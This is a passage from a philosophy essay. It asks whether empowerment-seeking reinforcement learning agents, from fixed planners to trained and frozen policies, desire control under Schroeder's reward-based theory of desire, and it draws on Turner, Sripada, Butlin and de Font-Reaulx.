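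Arpaly and Schroeder rejected this option because predictions, unlike desires, are true or false. Pober replies that a desire and a prediction can have the same content, and that their opposite directions of fit concern what one should do with that content.

### Four empowerment agents

Tan applies the reward theory to an actor-critic program that balances a pole on a cart, and concludes that the program plausibly has desires. None of these philosophers discuss empowerment, so the following verdicts apply their definition to new cases.

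The first agent is a planner with a fixed world model, like the ones in the block world. Reaching a state of higher empowerment does not change how it chooses next time. No outcome acts as a reward for it, so on this theory it has no intrinsic desire for control. It has no instrumental desires either, because Arpaly and Schroeder derive those from intrinsic desires and beliefs.

A planner that updates its world model learns from whether its predictions were right, not from reward. Suppose it has pushed a door twice and the door opened once. If the door opens on the third push, the planner raises its estimate that a push will work from one half to two thirds. It makes the same correction whether the door leads to a hall with 6 bits of empowerment or a cupboard with none. The case would be less clear if its designers made the model learn faster where empowerment is high, because the experiment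 on hearing suggests that reward can also improve perception.

The third system is a policy in training, together with its estimator and the program that updates it. Suppose the system predicts 1 bit of empowerment on entering a room and the estimator computes 3. The program uses the difference, δ = 2, to make the moves that led there more probable. This fits the pattern in Schroeder's definition of intrinsic desire, so if the estimator represents control and belongs to the same agent as the policy, that agent has an intrinsic desire for control.

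In the fourth case, training is over and the policy is frozen. It may move exactly as before, but it no longer learns from high empowerment. If the estimator and the updating program have also been removed, the theory gives no reason to think that what is left desires control.

On the action-based theories, the planner had the strongest claim to want control and the system in training a weaker one. The reward theory reverses that ranking, with the awkward consequence that a planner can build a bridge over lava without wanting anything. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that reinforcement learners that use a model to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. A hard-coded planner isn't a reinforcement learner, but if searching ahead is what matters, it would also act for reasons, even though it would have no desires on the reward theory.

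The evidence from dopamine can't settle whether desire is what an agent learns from. In animals, the same system drives both learning and action, so it is a good candidate for desire whichever of the two matters more. In empowerment agents the two can be separate: the planner uses its evaluation to choose actions but learns nothing from it, while the policy learns from the bonus, which affects its actions only through that learning. Someone who thinks desire is essentially a state that guides action can accept everything Schroeder reports about the brain and still say that the planner has the desire.

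### Whether the estimator belongs to the agent

In reinforcement learning, reward usually comes from the environment. Mohamed and Rezende, following Singh and colleagues, divide the environment into an external part, where the agent observes and acts, and an internal part, which processes its observations and computes its reward. They treat the internal part as belonging to the agent's decision-making system. On this view, an empowerment estimator plays roughly the same role for the agent as the dopamine system does for a rat.

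The tabular agent of Mantiuk and colleagues fits the picture better than the ant of Ji and colleagues. The tabular agent computes its empowerment throughout learning from its own record of what its actions have led to, so there is a good case for counting its estimator as part of the agent. The ant's bonus comes from networks that its actor never uses to choose actions and that can be deleted after training.

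The ant's estimator may be more like the trainer of Turner's robot. The trainer judges whether the trash is in the can, and the robot learns from that judgment. It would be odd to conclude that the robot desires a clean floor because the trainer recognises one. If the estimator is as separate from the ant as the trainer is from the robot, the ant has no desire for control on these grounds. At most, the system made up of the ant and the training program has that desire.

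Physical location probably doesn't determine whether a system that drives learning belongs to the agent. If a surgeon moved a rat's dopamine system into a box and connected it by radio, it would still be the rat's as long as it responded to the rat's own perceptions and drove its learning as before. There is a similar case for treating an estimator as the agent's own if it uses the policy's own observations and stays connected to the policy, even if it runs on another computer. The case is much weaker if the designers connect the estimator for a week and it uses information the policy never receives.

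On Schroeder's theory, an agent can contain an empowerment estimator without desiring control. Mohamed and Rezende's maze agent is an example. Their picture makes the estimator part of the agent, but the agent used its empowerment estimates to choose moves and did not learn from them as rewards.

### Whether the reward represents control

To desire control, an agent must be able to represent it. Schroeder takes the ability to misrepresent the world as a mark of representation. An empowerment estimator can output a wrong number, but that number misrepresents control only if it is supposed to represent control. If a network outputs high values wherever the floor is open, it might be misrepresenting control or correctly representing open floor.

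One way to decide what the network represents is to ask what it is for. Tan relies on a theory that ties a representation's content to its function. On this theory, if the designers trained the network to estimate how well actions can be inferred from their outcomes, then that is what it represents, and its errors on ice or in corners are errors about control. A philosopher who thinks that content depends on what the network responds to could say instead that it represents open floor, and the system in training would then desire open floor. The system that rewards policies can pursue a correlate of control instead of control itself, just as the policies can.

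According to Pober, Arpaly and Schroeder hold that the received-reward signal doesn't represent anything. It can't be wrong about how much reward the organism is getting, because it determines that amount. If an empowerment bonus plays this role, the number given to the policy doesn't represent control, and we have to look for a representation of control among the states that produce the number.

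Representations of control are easy to find in the tabular agent, because its counts represent what each action leads to. A network that maps an image of the room directly to a number may have no internal representation of control. It might then constitute various situations as rewards, such as standing in the middle of an arena or next to a ball, rather than control itself. The planner explicitly represents the possible results of its actions but learns nothing from their value, so the agent with the clearest representation of control may fail the definition's learning requirement.

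### What freezing takes away

Engineers can "freeze" a policy in several ways, which have different consequences for Schroeder's theory. If they pause training overnight, the estimator and the updating program are still connected to the policy. As in sleep, the organisation that Schroeder identifies with a standing desire is intact, so the desire remains.

Suppose instead that the estimator keeps running and the program keeps computing δ, but the engineers have set the update size to zero. Tan argues that a reward signal creates a potential for learning, whether or not learning follows. In the rats with blocked receptors, stimulation presumably still released dopamine, but no learning followed. It would be strange to say that sugar stopped being a reward for the blocked parts of the brain and became one again when the drug wore off. By the same reasoning, temporarily setting the update size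 to zero need not end the desire. If the setting is permanent, it is harder to see what potential for learning is left.

If the engineers copy only the ant's actor into a new robot, this theory implies that the desire ends, even though the robot will still walk to the middle of its arena. For an action-based theorist, this is a good reason to reject the theory, because a desire disappears without any change in what the agent does. Schroeder's defenders already allow that a desire's strength can stay the same while its effects on action vary with mood or tiredness. Here they would also have to accept that the effects can stay the same when the desire is gone. The same thing could happen gradually during training. Garg and colleagues phase out their empowerment term, so any desire for control it gave the system would end with it, whatever habits it left behind.

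Pober's version only partly supports attributing desires to frozen agents that act on Q-values. After freezing, the Crafter agent of Ji and colleagues still predicts how much empowerment each action will bring. This fits Pober's claim that to desire something is to expect, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding. But he also identifies the desire with a standing readiness to treat signs of that thing as the basis for a learning signal, and the agent loses that readiness if its learning is permanently removed.

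But freezing a network's parameters doesn't always stop it from learning. The recurrent network in the two-lever example had fixed parameters, yet it switched levers when the payouts changed. If it represents payouts and those representations drive the right kind of learning, then payouts are rewards for it, and on Schroeder's theory it may desire them. A frozen empowerment policy that tried the switches in a new room and kept returning to those that responded would be a similar candidate for having desires.

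How much freezing matters also depends on what one thinks learning is for. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call it a dogma to treat learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. If training is a search for a solution, the frozen policy is the finished agent and the estimator was only a tool for making it, whereas if learning is continual adaptation, freezing takes away one of the agent's abilities.

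### Reward as a teacher and reward as a target

Schroeder's theory defines desire in terms of reward, but it is compatible with Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target. On his theory, the object of a desire is whatever the organism represents as rewarding, so Juan desires his partner's approval and not the pulse of dopamine that follows it. He would desire the dopamine signal too only if he represented it and that representation contributed to further reward signals. The ant's estimator scores the state of the ant and its surroundings but not its own output, so nothing in the ant's training constitutes a high output as a reward in this sense.

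Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, makes a similar distinction using the example of a football fan who becomes attached to the Detroit Lions through good times with his father and friends. The team is the "reward object" out in the world, and it becomes the source of reward signals in his head.

Turner and Schroeder are also talking about different systems. Turner asks what a trained network's own processing aims at. Schroeder's theory is about the whole learning system, including whatever produces the reward. In CoinRun, agents got a reward for reaching the coin. If we count the source of the reward as part of the system, the system desired the coin during training, even though the policy was learning to run to the right. That desire had little effect on what the agent did, but it would affect what the agent *learns* to do once the coin's position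 varies in training.

Some disagreement remains. Sripada holds that the reward function determines what an agent seeks for its own sake. He argues that an agent rewarded more for cheese than for grapes might choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but not knowingly and competently. Turner denies that reward functions represent goals in realistic settings. Sripada's claim is about an agent that predicts its rewards accurately and makes no mistakes, whereas Turner's agents have explored too little to predict them accurately. They could agree about what each agent will do and still disagree about whether the reward function determines what matters to an agent that is far from perfect.

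One could also deny that a reward function is any kind of desire. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that people value things in several ways, including through desires and preferences of various kinds and, if they learn by reinforcement, through reward functions as well. On this view, a system trained with an empowerment bonus could have a reward function that favours control without desiring control.

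In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk about natural agents, de Font-Reaulx (2026) tries to separate the two roles of reward in standard reinforcement learning, where a single number both teaches the agent and defines what it should maximise. He doubts that anything in people plays both roles. If reward is the innate signal that comes from food, sex or injury, then love and science are only means to that signal, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. If reward is the satisfaction of goals such as proving a theorem, we have to explain how people acquire those goals, and learning can explain this only if it already has a target.

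De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and maximize. He compares them with signals from the retina, which help us estimate an object's distance but are not themselves what we estimate. Someone who learns that a reward signal is artificial can discount it, just as they can discount an optical illusion. Unlike Turner, de Font-Reaulx thinks all motivation has a single target, which stays the same as the agent learns.

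He also gives a condition under which ordinary reinforcement learning still finds the right values in small environments. Let u be the basic value of a step and o the signal the agent receives. The signal may be noisy, but it has to be right on average for each step:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}\big] = u(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

If the signal misleads systematically, learning fails. His example is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar.

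The same condition applies to an empowerment bonus, with true empowerment as u and the estimate as o. Random errors don't violate it, because they average out. The variational estimate violates it wherever its decoder is imperfect, because the estimate is too low on average there. An estimator that always outputs 5 bits for a dead room also violates it. An agent of the kind de Font-Reaulx describes could notice that nothing in the room responds, conclude that the estimate is wrong, and leave. An ordinary value learner stores only the rewards it has received from the estimator, so it comes to prefer the dead room.
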